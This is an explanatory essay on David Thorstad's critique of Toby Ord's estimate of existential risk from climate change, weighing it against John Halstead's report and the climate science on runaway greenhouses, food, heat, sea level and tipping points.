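# David Thorstad's critique of effective altruist estimates of existential risk from climate change

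## What do Thorstad's climate posts discuss, and which estimates do they dispute?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, writes *Reflective Altruism*, a blog about effective altruism. This movement uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. In his series "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad argues that many effective altruists overstate the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently ruin its future. He takes climate change as his first case, and in Parts 2 to 5 he disputes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster in the next hundred years. His main evidence is a report by John Halstead, a researcher who shares much of Ord's outlook but whose own estimates are near 1 in 100,000.

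### The author and the blog

Thorstad finished his doctorate at Harvard in May 2020, according to Vanderbilt University's *David Thorstad* page, and then joined the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center for research on how to do the most good. Much of his work concerns bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and information should reason. At Oxford he also worked on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists him as an editor of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett.

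Thorstad announced his blog, then titled *Ineffective Altruism*, to effective altruists in December 2022. In the announcement, *New blog* (2022), he denied wanting to ridicule the movement or persuade anyone to leave it, but the blog's title undercut that message. Five months later, in *Blog update* (2023), he explained that he had changed the title because it had "hit much harder" than he intended and overlapped with an older online discussion he wanted no part of.

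The same update has a list of philosophical views that he accepts or finds sympathetic, and for a critic of longtermism it is an unusual list:

- consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes;
- totalism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, so that extra happy lives make the world better;
- expected value maximization, the rule of weighing each possible result by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total;
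- fanaticism, the philosophers' name for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain.

Someone who rejects one of these commitments can reject many longtermist arguments without examining any risk estimates. Thorstad mostly does not argue this way. In a later *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) describes the main aim of his research as showing how a person with roughly these commitments could still doubt longtermism. His case therefore depends heavily on the probabilities.

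### Extinction, existential catastrophe and ordinary catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, which for Ord includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the death of every human. If a disaster threw the world back to pre-industrial farming and the survivors never managed to industrialize again, Ord would call it an existential catastrophe even though humanity had survived. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover, such as a famine that kills a billion people and takes a century to overcome.

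Most people would see all of these as terrible and might not care much about the labels. Longtermists care a great deal, because an existential catastrophe also takes away the lives, or the good lives, that people would otherwise have had for thousands or millions of years afterward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the idea in a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom valued the expected loss at more than 10^16 human lives, and that was his conservative figure, without space settlement or minds running as software. He then asked what a very small reduction in the risk would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8, so the sum is

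10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million lives for a change in probability that nobody could measure.

Thorstad thinks that calculations like this contain mistakes, such as confusing the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk during a shorter period. He accepts that the distinction between catastrophic and existential risks matters. When a reader of his first announcement remarked that both are bad and call for much the same response, Thorstad answered that "pretty bad" can cover differences of many orders of magnitude. The number of possible future people is so large, he wrote, that "I'd need a Latin textbook before I knew how to say it". In an application for $1,000 to cover the blog's running costs, he warned that to readers who believe near-term existential risk is very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born."

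The distinction also limits his claim about the climate. In the same exchange with readers, he said that worst-case warming worried him a good deal, but that he thought outright extinction was very unlikely even in the worst cases. His position is consistent with warming killing a great many people.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys existential risks and includes a table of his personal estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The most relevant entries are below, with a column added to show their size relative to his estimate for climate change.

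| Hazard | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Relative to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | 33 |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 | 100 |
| All existential risk | about 1 in 6 | 167 |

"Unaligned AI" roughly means AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human values. The total includes risks not listed in this table, such as 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from a mixed group of others, including nanotechnology and dystopian governments.

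The essay *Critical review of The Precipice* attributes to AI about ten of the seventeen percentage points in Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of total existential risk. Climate change contributes so little that, if the hazards are independent, removing it would lower the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ord's total would therefore barely change even if Thorstad were right about everything he says on climate. His climate posts matter to the larger dispute only if they show something about how people in this field arrive at their estimates.

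Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers in the table as precise or completely objective, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. In the caption he added that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For climate change, that gives a range from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA (2020) called the book excellent and the table useful but found this margin narrow, thinking that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain reasonable even after years of research. A commenter replied that Ord's two statements mean the same thing. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so claiming the right power of ten means claiming to be within a factor of about three. Ord's statements are therefore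 consistent, but the margin is no wider, and a figure like Halstead's falls well outside it.

### Halstead's report

Halstead began work on the report in 2021 as part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book arguing for longtermism to a general audience. The report was already out when Thorstad announced his blog in December 2022. The version on the book's website, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), has the same headline risk figures as the original summary.

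Halstead wrote his report to help people decide where to put their time and money to do the most good, given what everyone else is already doing. He helped set up a climate fund at the charity Founders Pledge, and he would like governments and private donors to spend more on climate change. But he concludes that additional people and money are needed more urgently for work on engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war, because so few people work on them. Thorstad therefore relies on evidence from someone who disagrees with him about the other risks. He uses Halstead's low estimate of climate risk, which Halstead offers partly to argue that longtermists should put their effort elsewhere, to ask how a prominent longtermist came to publish a much higher one.

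The estimate has three parts: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming those emissions will cause, and how much harm the warming will do. Much of the reassurance comes from the first two parts, which make the hottest scenarios, where extinction is easiest to imagine, very unlikely. Halstead puts the most likely warming under current policy at around 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, the chance of 4°C at around 5%, and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%.

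Halstead's conclusion is often summarized as "about 1 in 100,000", a figure that appears in his report twice with different meanings. One concerns direct risk, which comes from physical effects of warming such as heat, crop failure and rising seas. Halstead built several models of the chance that these effects kill everyone, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 "over all time", so the figure is close to a ceiling. The other concerns indirect risk, which warming adds by making other disasters more likely, above all a war between great powers. His best guess for the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route is "on the order of 1 in 100,000", and he struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000.

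He trusts the indirect figure less. He says many of the considerations behind it are hard to quantify because "there is essentially no literature on them", and he warns that a model can give a false sense of precision and anchor readers on a number before anyone has checked it. He published the model anyway because, he argues, people who refuse to quantify still make judgments about the same questions, only less openly.

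Halstead's direct estimate covers all future time and Ord's covers one century, so the real gap on extinction is at least a hundredfold. But the direct estimate counts only extinction, while Ord also counts permanent collapse and dystopia. Halstead's indirect estimate is closer to Ord's in the outcomes it includes. His best guess there is again about a hundred times lower than Ord's, but the highest figure he could reach is 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's. Halstead's report therefore makes Ord's figure look like a pessimistic extreme but doesn't rule it out.

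### Why climate came first, and what each post covers

Thorstad said he started with climate change, which adds little to Ord's total, because climate risks are "among the most empirically tractable risks" and because a frequently cited estimate of them seemed to him much too high. Scientists can measure how crops respond to heat and reconstruct the climates of the distant past. Nobody has comparable records for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, where, he said, the nature of the subject makes evidence harder to get. An outsider can therefore check a published estimate of climate risk against a large scientific literature, which is rare in this field.

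Noah Scales, one of the first readers to comment, objected that Thorstad was judging two effective altruists, Ord and Halstead, against each other, when mainstream climate researchers see more danger than either of them does. He asked Thorstad to explain where both go wrong. Thorstad replied that the climate posts were a first case study and that sharper disagreements with the movement would follow. This reply explains why he chose climate change better than it explains why he relied on Halstead. Relying on Halstead has an advantage, since effective altruists cannot easily dismiss him as hostile, but it also means that any mistake in Halstead's report carries over into Thorstad's argument.

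Part 1 introduces the series. In Part 2, Thorstad examines Ord's discussion in *The Precipice* and argues that it gives too little support for his estimate of 1 in 1,000. From Part 3 on, he uses Halstead's report to argue for a stronger claim, that large estimates of near-term climate risk have no credible scientific basis. This claim needs separate evidence because Ord's estimate could be right even if his argument for it is weak.

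Part 3 of Thorstad's series covers the evidence on crop failure and heat stress. Part 4 covers sea level rise, the record of past climates, and tipping points, which are thresholds past which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own. Part 5 covers two extreme states of a planet's atmosphere. In a moist greenhouse, the planet settles into a hot, stable state in which the upper atmosphere is wet enough for water to escape slowly to space. In a runaway greenhouse, the planet absorbs more heat than its wet atmosphere can radiate, and it warms until the oceans evaporate. He also draws lessons from the climate case in Part 5. The series turns to AI in Part 6 and later to biological risks.

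This outline lists only direct risks. It does not include war, which Halstead thinks is the main route by which climate change could lead to an existential catastrophe. War is also the one route for which his range reaches as high as Ord's estimate.

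## Does Ord's reasoning support a 1 in 1,000 risk from climate change?

Ord's 1 in 1,000 is his estimate of the chance that warming will destroy humanity in a way that neither he nor the climate models had accounted for. While writing *The Precipice*, he looked at several specific ways this could happen and found each of them unlikely or survivable. He explained this in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), published the week the book came out.

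In Part 2, Thorstad concludes that Ord's estimate has too little support. Whether that is fair depends on what kind of probability Ord meant and how much of the danger we can already rule out on physical grounds.

### The dangers Ord considered

Ord first considered a runaway greenhouse effect, which would leave Earth like Venus and which he hoped to dismiss. According to a paper he found in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this unless the Sun were brighter or closer. He thought the paper was probably right, but didn't want to rely too heavily on a single study. Then he learned that scientists were less sure about a moist greenhouse effect, which might warm Earth by about 40°C. He said the two outcomes were practically the same to a layman, so he found it alarming to be reassured about only one of them. He expected neither, but couldn't rule them out with much confidence.

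Ord also considered two natural stores of carbon, the frozen ground of the far north (permafrost) and methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the ocean floor. He estimated that the clathrates alone hold about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. For comparison, Halstead puts total emissions from fossil fuels and cement up to 2017 at 431 billion tonnes. Studies suggested that burning 5,000 billion tonnes would cause 9 to 13°C of warming. Scientists mostly expect these stores to remain in place or to leak over many centuries, but Ord could find no firm upper bound.

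Ord's other worry was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The accepted range in 2020 was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value was in it. Within that range, warming could be anywhere from 1.5°C after one doubling to 9°C after two.

Yet Ord doubted that even this much heat would end civilization. He had looked at models of up to 20°C of warming and still saw substantial habitable areas, especially along coasts and on high plateaus such as Tibet. The habitable world would be smaller and a great many people would die, but he saw no reason why civilization could not flourish there. He told Wiblin and colleagues, "I just don't know of any effect that could plausibly cause" extinction or irreversible collapse.

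Ord separately estimated how much warming adds to other existential risks, for instance by straining relations between countries, and guessed between 0.1% and 1%. His 1 in 1,000 therefore covers only the risk from warming itself. Halstead's range for indirect risk, which has an upper end of 1 in 1,000, should be compared with Ord's second, larger guess.

### Why people cannot boil the oceans

Some warming causes more warming. When sea ice melts, for example, dark water replaces a bright surface and absorbs more sunlight. In Dessler (2026), in *Don't panic*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes the strength of such feedbacks with a number f, the extra warming that each degree produces on its next trip round the loop. An initial warming ΔT then grows to

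ΔT × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = ΔT / (1 − f).

If f is below 1, each round of feedback adds less warming than the one before, and the total is finite. If f reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking, and the result is runaway warming that continues until it meets a physical limit. Dessler estimates that Earth's combined f is between 0.5 and 0.75. Doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming without feedbacks, so these values imply 2.4 to 4.8°C with them.

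The formula also shows why the high end of climate sensitivity is so hard to estimate precisely. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.6°C to the result, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 adds more than 3°C.

Water vapor feedback drives a runaway greenhouse. A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates away as much heat as it absorbs. If it absorbs more, it warms, and a warmer planet normally radiates more until the two match again. But warm air also holds more water vapor, which blocks infrared radiation. In a hot and very wet atmosphere, heat from the surface can no longer escape directly. The radiation that reaches space comes from a layer high up, and the physics of condensing water fixes the temperature of that layer however hot the ground becomes. Heating the surface further then does not increase the outgoing radiation.

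Physicists call this ceiling the Simpson-Nakajima limit. If a planet absorbs more than the limit, no surface temperature can restore the balance.

Dessler gives the limit as 280 to 290 watts per square meter. Earth now absorbs about 240, which leaves a margin of at least 40. Each doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 more watts per square meter, so closing the gap would take ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the pre-industrial concentration. That is about 280,000 parts per million, more than a quarter of the air. This estimate is rough because it treats trapped heat as extra sunlight, but it leaves a lot of room for error.

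Halstead's threshold is much lower. He writes that a runaway greenhouse would need more than 3,000 parts per million "at the very least", and that recoverable fossil fuels cannot get us there. A simple calculation supports the second claim. He puts recoverable carbon at 3,000 billion tonnes at most. If people burned it all and every tonne stayed in the air, the concentration would rise from his figure of 415 parts per million to about 1,800. Adding all of Ord's clathrates would take it past 4,000, which is still below Dessler's threshold but above Halstead's. Ruling out a runaway greenhouse at Halstead's threshold therefore also depends on his claim that most of the methane would never reach the atmosphere.

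James Hansen, one of the best-known climate scientists, was once more worried, writing that burning all the oil, gas and coal, and then the tar sands and tar shale, would make a runaway greenhouse "a dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson (2012) quoted that claim at the start of a review of the physics, which they wrote to find out whether people could make the planet uninhabitable. Hansen has since backed away from it. In a draft chapter (Hansen 2026, *The Venus Syndrome & Runaway Climate*), he writes that he "stumbled" in his earlier book by failing to separate the fate of Venus from a runaway climate. He now uses "runaway climate" to mean a climate pushed past a point of no return, which Dessler would call a tipping point.

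Dessler himself considers a true runaway greenhouse impossible on any timescale people care about, though the slowly brightening Sun might cause one in a billion years or two. He adds that "not Venus" is a very low bar, and that 1.5°C of warming is already doing damage.

Thorstad takes up both greenhouse states in Part 5. On the runaway greenhouse the physics is firmly on his side.

### The moist greenhouse is harder to dismiss

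Dessler's calculation does not rule out a moist greenhouse, because a planet in that state stays under the radiation ceiling. Today a cold layer several miles up freezes most of the water out of rising air and keeps the upper atmosphere dry. If the whole atmosphere warms enough, more water vapor gets past this layer, ultraviolet light splits it, and the hydrogen escapes into space. Losing an ocean this way would take far longer than humans have existed, and the heat would kill people long before the water ran out.

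A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected sharply to Halstead's treatment of the moist greenhouse. The reader understood him to say that the threshold for this state was 67°C and that its main danger was the loss of the oceans. The reader thought 67°C was the average temperature at which the planet would settle *after* the change. The tipping point might come after only 10°C of warming, and the jump might then take between 4 and 40 years, according to a study of water-covered worlds. If so, the reader argued, the catastrophe could happen within a century and Ord's estimate was justified.

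Halstead conceded part of this. He replied that someone else had raised problems with the same passage and that he needed to revise it, though he still thought Ord's estimate was too high. The summary of his 2023 version keeps the runaway threshold from the original forum summary, *Climate change and longtermism*. If he did revise the passage, his headline estimate did not change.

In Halstead's worst case, where people burn all the fossil fuels, the most likely warming is 7°C and there is a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. A tipping point near 10°C would lie within that range. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the models with such a low tipping point are right, and that nobody would survive crossing it. The chance of people burning all the fossil fuels would then have to be about 6% to reach Ord's 1 in 1,000, since 0.06 × 1/6 × 1/10 = 0.001. That looks much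 too high, because Halstead struggles to find any plausible scenario in which they do, as it would take big advances in coal extraction and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy. But on the same assumptions, a 0.06% chance would be enough to produce Halstead's own estimate of 1 in 100,000 from this route alone.

Ord's reviewers included Andrew Watson, and Ord thanks Colin Goldblatt for advice. Watson and Goldblatt wrote the 2012 review, so their involvement is a reason to take Ord's account of the physics seriously, though it doesn't mean that either of them endorsed his probabilities.

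### What kind of probability is 1 in 1,000?

A reader who sees Ord's number in a table might take it as the chance that a *known* process kills everyone or permanently ruins civilization. Supporting that would require estimating the probability of each step from emissions to warming to deaths. Ord doesn't do this, and the steps he does discuss count against such a risk being that high. The 1,800 parts per million mentioned above is about 2.7 doublings, which at a high climate sensitivity of 5°C would cause about 13°C of warming, well short of the 20°C at which he still saw room for people to live. This assumes that sensitivity doesn't rise as the planet heats up, which it might. Read this way, the estimate is undersupported, as Thorstad argues.

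Ord himself told Wiblin and colleagues that the 1 in 1,000 came mainly from concern that the models aren't good enough and that the fatal mechanism might be one nobody has thought of. People are changing the climate at what may be an unprecedented rate. If climate change did destroy us, he said, we would look foolish for having relied on scientists' checks of the pathways they knew about. His example was nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Researchers didn't notice this possibility until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first nuclear weapons were built.

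This is a reasonable worry, but the example of nuclear winter gives it less support than it seems to. Ord says that few people had been searching for such mechanisms before the 1980s, while climate science is an enormous field. Research on extreme warming is more limited, though. Ord wants much more of it, and Halstead calls the literature on warming above 4.4°C sparse. The discovery of nuclear winter also did not give scientists a route to extinction. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord says that with current arsenals there is no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to the end of humanity.

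Even an allowance for unknown risks needs a specific size. One way to test that size is to ask how likely a hidden, civilization-ending mechanism would have to be at a given level of warming to justify it. The table below uses Halstead's probabilities of warming under current policy, and dividing by them gives the last two columns.

| Warming | Chance of that warming | Chance of catastrophe needed for 1 in 1,000 | Chance needed for 1 in 100,000 |
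|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C, older view | 10% or more | 1% or less | 0.01% or less |
| 4°C, newer view | about 5% | about 2% | about 0.02% |
| 6°C, newer view | well below 1% | well above 10% | well above 0.1% |

On the older view of emissions, Ord's estimate required only a 1% chance that 6°C of warming would cause an existential catastrophe in some unforeseen way. Many careful people would accept that. On the newer view, the estimate requires either a chance well over 10% or an unforeseen catastrophe at lower temperatures. A chance that high needs evidence, perhaps a record of how often well-studied systems turn out to have hidden ways of failing disastrously, and Ord has only one example of such a failure.

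A participant in the forum discussion of *The most important climate change uncertainty* argued that a model can't give a reasonable estimate of how likely a phenomenon is if it leaves that phenomenon out. The participant was criticizing economic models that omit war and mass migration, but the point applies here too. The participant added that these omissions weren't a good reason to think the risk of collapse was very high. Our ignorance is a reason not to rule out a catastrophe, but it doesn't help us choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000.

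This causes trouble for Halstead as well. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that his analysis contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk is 1 in 100 if it does. Those two numbers alone give a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times his estimate. Few people who have worked with complicated models would claim to be more than 99% sure that theirs had no serious mistake. Halstead himself mentions one possible source of error. In some models, changes in cloud cover add 8°C within years or decades once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million. He thinks concentrations that high are now hard to reach, but says there may be other damaging tipping points that nobody knows about.

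A forum commenter called Ramiro also defended Ord, though he liked Thorstad's analysis and only wanted a caveat. He wrote that Ord was basically updating a prior for human extinction (a probability assigned before looking at the details), rather than running a complex scenario analysis as Halstead had. Thorstad thanked Ramiro in his reply but did not address the point about priors.

Ord has a prior of this kind for natural hazards. Modern humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk in each had been 1%, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk must be far lower. He puts it at around 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards together, excluding pandemics because human activity can help start and spread them. A 1 in 1,000 risk from climate change would make it ten times as dangerous as asteroids, supervolcanoes and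 every other hazard in that total combined. It might be, since the long record of survival covers nothing quite like it. But the tenfold increase then depends entirely on Ord's judgment that the change is very large and very fast. Good evidence for the increase would show how often comparable warming in the past wiped out species as widespread and adaptable as ours.

So Thorstad's verdict in Part 2 holds on every reading, though for different reasons. His stronger claim, that large estimates have no credible scientific basis, is right about the known mechanisms. But it doesn't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100,000, because model error alone could plausibly keep it above that. A risk of about 1 in 10,000 seems at least as easy to defend as either man's number, and it is also outside the factor-of-three margin that Ord allowed for his estimate.

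### Ord's view in 2024

In the 2024 talk, Ord said that climate risk had gone down, partly because the world is no longer on the worst emissions path, which lay behind many of the most dire predictions. It is now heading for a path between the two lowest of the four standard ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to between 2.5 and 4°C. When Ord wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C, and "a lot of the existential risk" came from that possibility. The panel now puts the chance of a value above 5°C at about 5%.

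Ord gave no new number. He said his estimates were rounded, "usually to the nearest factor of 10", and that none had moved very far. Such rounding can hide sizeable changes. But if much of the risk lay in extreme warming, and the chance of 6°C has dropped from over 10% to well below 1%, the risk should have fallen by roughly a factor of ten, enough to change even a rounded figure. Ord can avoid this conclusion only if most of his 1 in 1,000 came from surprises at moderate temperatures, or from a general distrust of models, which better models do little to reduce.

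A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* thought Ord had left out a change in the opposite direction. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of serious harm, in some cases by about a degree. The commenter was a little suspicious of the chart showing this. If the chart is right, the change cancels much of the good news about ordinary climate damage, because expected warming under current policy has fallen by only about 1.3°C, from 4°C to 2.7°C. The change matters much less for extinction, which depends on the hottest scenarios. Even the "hothouse Earth" that scientists warned of in a recent paper, as reported in Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*, would be about 5°C warmer than the pre-industrial world, a small fraction of the warming in a moist greenhouse.

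## Could hunger, heat, rising seas or social collapse make warming an existential risk?

Recent projections of warming are close to the 2.7°C that Halstead thought most likely in 2022. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme expected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges.

*Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* points out that forecasters used to expect more warming, partly because they greatly underestimated how fast renewable energy would get cheaper. Halstead also expected climate policy to keep getting stricter, citing the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law that the Senate passed while he was writing. Congress cut back many of the law's clean-energy subsidies in 2025, so this expectation now looks weaker. That matters because his estimate that the chance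 of more than 4.4°C of warming is below 1% holds only "given likely trends in policy".

Researchers have studied the effects of warming up to 4.4°C in great detail, and Halstead finds nothing in their work that comes close to extinction. There is little research on greater warming, and there he relies mostly on such warming being unlikely. The evidence that Thorstad takes from Halstead in Parts 3 and 4 is therefore much stronger for warming below 4.4°C than above it.

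### Hunger and heat

High temperatures and drought cut harvests, and the worst losses will probably come in poor countries near the equator whose farmers rely on rain. Halstead accepts this, but he concludes that the average person will eat more than today even at 4°C, because improving technology also raises yields. The study he uses to illustrate this stops at 2050, decades before anyone expects 4°C, so it can't support the claim on its own. A higher average could also hide famines in particular countries. Still, world harvests would have to fall far below these projections before hunger threatened humanity as a whole.

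The environmental writer Mark Lynas expects far worse, putting the chance of civilization collapsing at 3°C of warming at 30 to 40%. In *A review of Our Final Warning*, Halstead argues that Lynas misread studies central to his case and mostly ignored people's ability to adapt. One study looked at what a drought like the 1930s Dust Bowl would do to American crops. Lynas took it to mean that farming in the United States would fail completely at 3°C. Halstead showed this reading to one of the study's authors, who said it was definitely wrong.

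Richards and colleagues (2023) projected about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100 if the world warms by 8 to 12°C or more. But they kept the area of cropland constant, which rules out farming land that becomes warm enough for crops. That much warming this century is also extremely unlikely according to Halstead's figures. More than 8 billion people are alive today, so billions would survive even in this projection. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors could rebuild.

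Unusual foods might also ease a food crisis. David Denkenberger, an engineer who reviewed Halstead's report, works with a group that studies seaweed and protein made with hydrogen for use after a global disaster. In the discussion of *Climate change and longtermism*, he said many of these foods would help if several of the world's main farming regions failed at once. But the group focuses on nuclear winter and had not modeled how seaweed would grow in a warming world.

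Heat can also kill people directly. We cool down by sweating, and in air that is hot and humid enough, sweat no longer evaporates fast enough to keep us alive. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that parts of the world would pass this limit at about 7°C of warming, which Halstead considers the most likely amount if people burn all the fossil fuels. People in those regions would have to stay in cooled buildings during the worst heat or leave, and many of the poorest could do neither. But a lot of land would remain habitable, so extreme heat alone is an implausible cause of extinction.

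*Existential Change*, a chapter in a scholarly book, objects to this kind of reasoning. It argues that some researchers ask whether warming would make Earth uninhabitable or farming impossible because those questions are easier than whether it would cause an existential catastrophe or a collapse. The objection seems right about collapse, since many governments have fallen while most of their territory was still habitable.

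### Rising seas and tipping points

On current policy, Halstead expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimeters this century and by 10 meters over 10,000 years. He says the outlook is deeply uncertain once warming passes 3°C, because the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. That would raise the sea by about 5 meters in a century and flood many crowded cities, especially in Asia. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Not really trying* includes an estimate that London could adapt to a rise of roughly 5 meters at most. In a plausible worst case, the sea could rise that much by 2150.

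Noah Scales, who had also questioned Thorstad's use of Halstead, asked Halstead why he had left out Greenland, whose ice could raise the sea by several more meters. Halstead agreed that the rise might be much larger than the usual estimates and that the IPCC's models omit many tipping points. A larger rise could greatly increase the number of cities lost, but it adds very little to the risk of extinction, since even the fast collapse amounts to 5 centimeters a year and people can move inland. The danger to civilization would come from where hundreds of millions of displaced people went and how their new neighbors treated them.

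Another of Halstead's main worries is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. If it collapsed, the lands around the North Atlantic would become colder and drier. More importantly, the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa would probably weaken. Models give a 1 to 5% chance of collapse at 4°C of warming, which Halstead thinks is probably too low. He thinks the humanitarian consequences could be dire, but farmers in other regions would still get rain.

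Scales also found that Halstead had understated how much carbon permafrost holds. Halstead gave a figure of about 1 trillion tonnes, but that covers only the top three meters of soil. The paper he cited gives a total, including deeper deposits, of between 1.7 and 2 trillion. The mistake matters less than its size suggests, because most of this carbon should stay in the ground this century. The IPCC projects that permafrost will release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide per degree of warming by 2100. At 2.7°C that is about 49 billion tonnes, roughly a ninth of what people had emitted from fossil fuels and cement by 2017. But the IPCC has low confidence in the timing and size of the release, and Scales objected that the projection leaves out a sudden burst of methane.

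Some models predict a rapid change in cloud cover, which would be far worse, bringing total warming to about 13°C. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, and that the extreme heat would last for millennia. Richards and colleagues project around ten times as many deaths at similar temperatures. Halstead admits that nobody has studied the effects of warming this extreme, so his number is a guess. His claim that emissions are now unlikely to cause this much warming is better supported.

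In *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, Abrams, Lade and colleagues (2025) write that irreversibility and deep uncertainty often set tipping points apart from other climate risks. Both make Halstead's low probabilities harder to trust. If a harm is irreversible, people can't correct a wrong estimate after seeing the first damage.

### Past warm periods

Halstead also points out that Earth has been more than 17°C warmer than today several times without feedbacks killing all life. He finds that over the past 145 million years, hot periods and rapid warming did not coincide with ecological disaster. Our ancestors lived through a climate about 4°C warmer than today's.

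Before then, the record is worse. The largest known mass extinction, at the end of the Permian about 252 million years ago, coincided with severe warming. Halstead discusses the theory that conditions such as the joining of the continents into one landmass had made life unusually vulnerable. He has also argued that volcanoes at the time erupted through salt deposits and released chemicals that modern emissions don't contain. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum cited newer studies in which larger temperature changes were associated with more extinctions. Halstead replied that he hadn't read them, but that the Permian warming was several times larger than what we now expect.

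This record is strong evidence against a few degrees of warming making the planet uninhabitable. It also provides some of the evidence needed on how widespread species fare when the climate changes. It is much weaker evidence about how civilization would fare. Small groups of early humans could follow their food when the climate shifted, but billions of people now depend on farms, ports and cities in fixed places. The last time Earth was 3°C warmer, about three million years ago, the sea was some 20 meters higher, but there were no ports or cities to flood.

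### Systemic risk

People might survive each of these harms separately and still fail to cope with several at once. Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread between connected systems, such as food, trade and government. Soon after Halstead published his report, critics on the forum complained that it never mentions this risk. One of them later explained the idea using a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, but it kills only people who are both allergic and exposed to it. On this view, warming might do most of its damage by making societies more vulnerable to other shocks.

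Halstead answered that every risk is either direct or indirect, so accurate estimates of both must give an accurate total. A critic replied that we could also sort every phenomenon by whether its name has an odd or even number of letters. Halstead accepted the comparison and said that anyone who correctly assessed the viruses with names of odd length and those with names of even length would have assessed the risk from viruses. He is right about the logic, but categories also affect what researchers look for. For example, someone who studies the effects of warming one by one could easily miss a famine that would happen only if a pandemic shut down trade in a year of bad harvests.

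He also asked for an example of a chain of failures that would end in catastrophe, and wondered why weather disasters hadn't started one in the 1920s or the 1980s, when countries were poorer and less able to cope. Deaths from weather disasters have fallen greatly over the past century. That is good evidence that ordinary disasters don't bring down civilization, but weak evidence about rare ones. If the chance of a global chain of failures were 5% per century, and today's tightly connected economy had existed for 40 years, the chance of seeing none so far would be 0.95^0.4, or about 98%.

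The best-known work on this subject is *Climate Endgame*, which Luke Kemp and colleagues published in August 2022. They argued that climate change could trigger failures in many systems at the same time, and that researchers neglect warming above 3°C. The paper came out two weeks before Halstead's report, too late for him to discuss it, though he said his report answers much of it. He rejected the claim of neglect, saying that a search for mentions of temperatures misses the many studies that use a high-emissions scenario, which implies 4 to 5°C by 2100. This seems a fair reply for warming up to about 4.4°C. Above that, Halstead says there is little research, so he and Kemp's group disagree less than their exchange suggests.

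### Economic damage and war

Economists who add up the harm from flooding, lost crops, heat deaths and other effects estimate the damage from 4°C of warming at about 5% of world output. Some studies of how temperature affects whole economies find about 25%, but Halstead trusts them less. If incomes would quadruple by 2100 without climate change, a 5% loss would leave people 3.8 times as rich as today on average, and a 25% loss three times as rich.

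These estimates leave out war, mass migration and most tipping points, which may be why the damage looks so small. Defenders of the models reply that if warming disrupts food, water and energy only slightly, it is hard to see what would set off a global collapse. This is a good answer if economists have measured that initial disruption correctly, which the University of Exeter's *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026) disputes. Drawing on climate scientists' judgment, it warns that the models governments and investors use increasingly understate the risks as the world moves toward 2°C. Still, the models would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the damage to look like the end of civilization.

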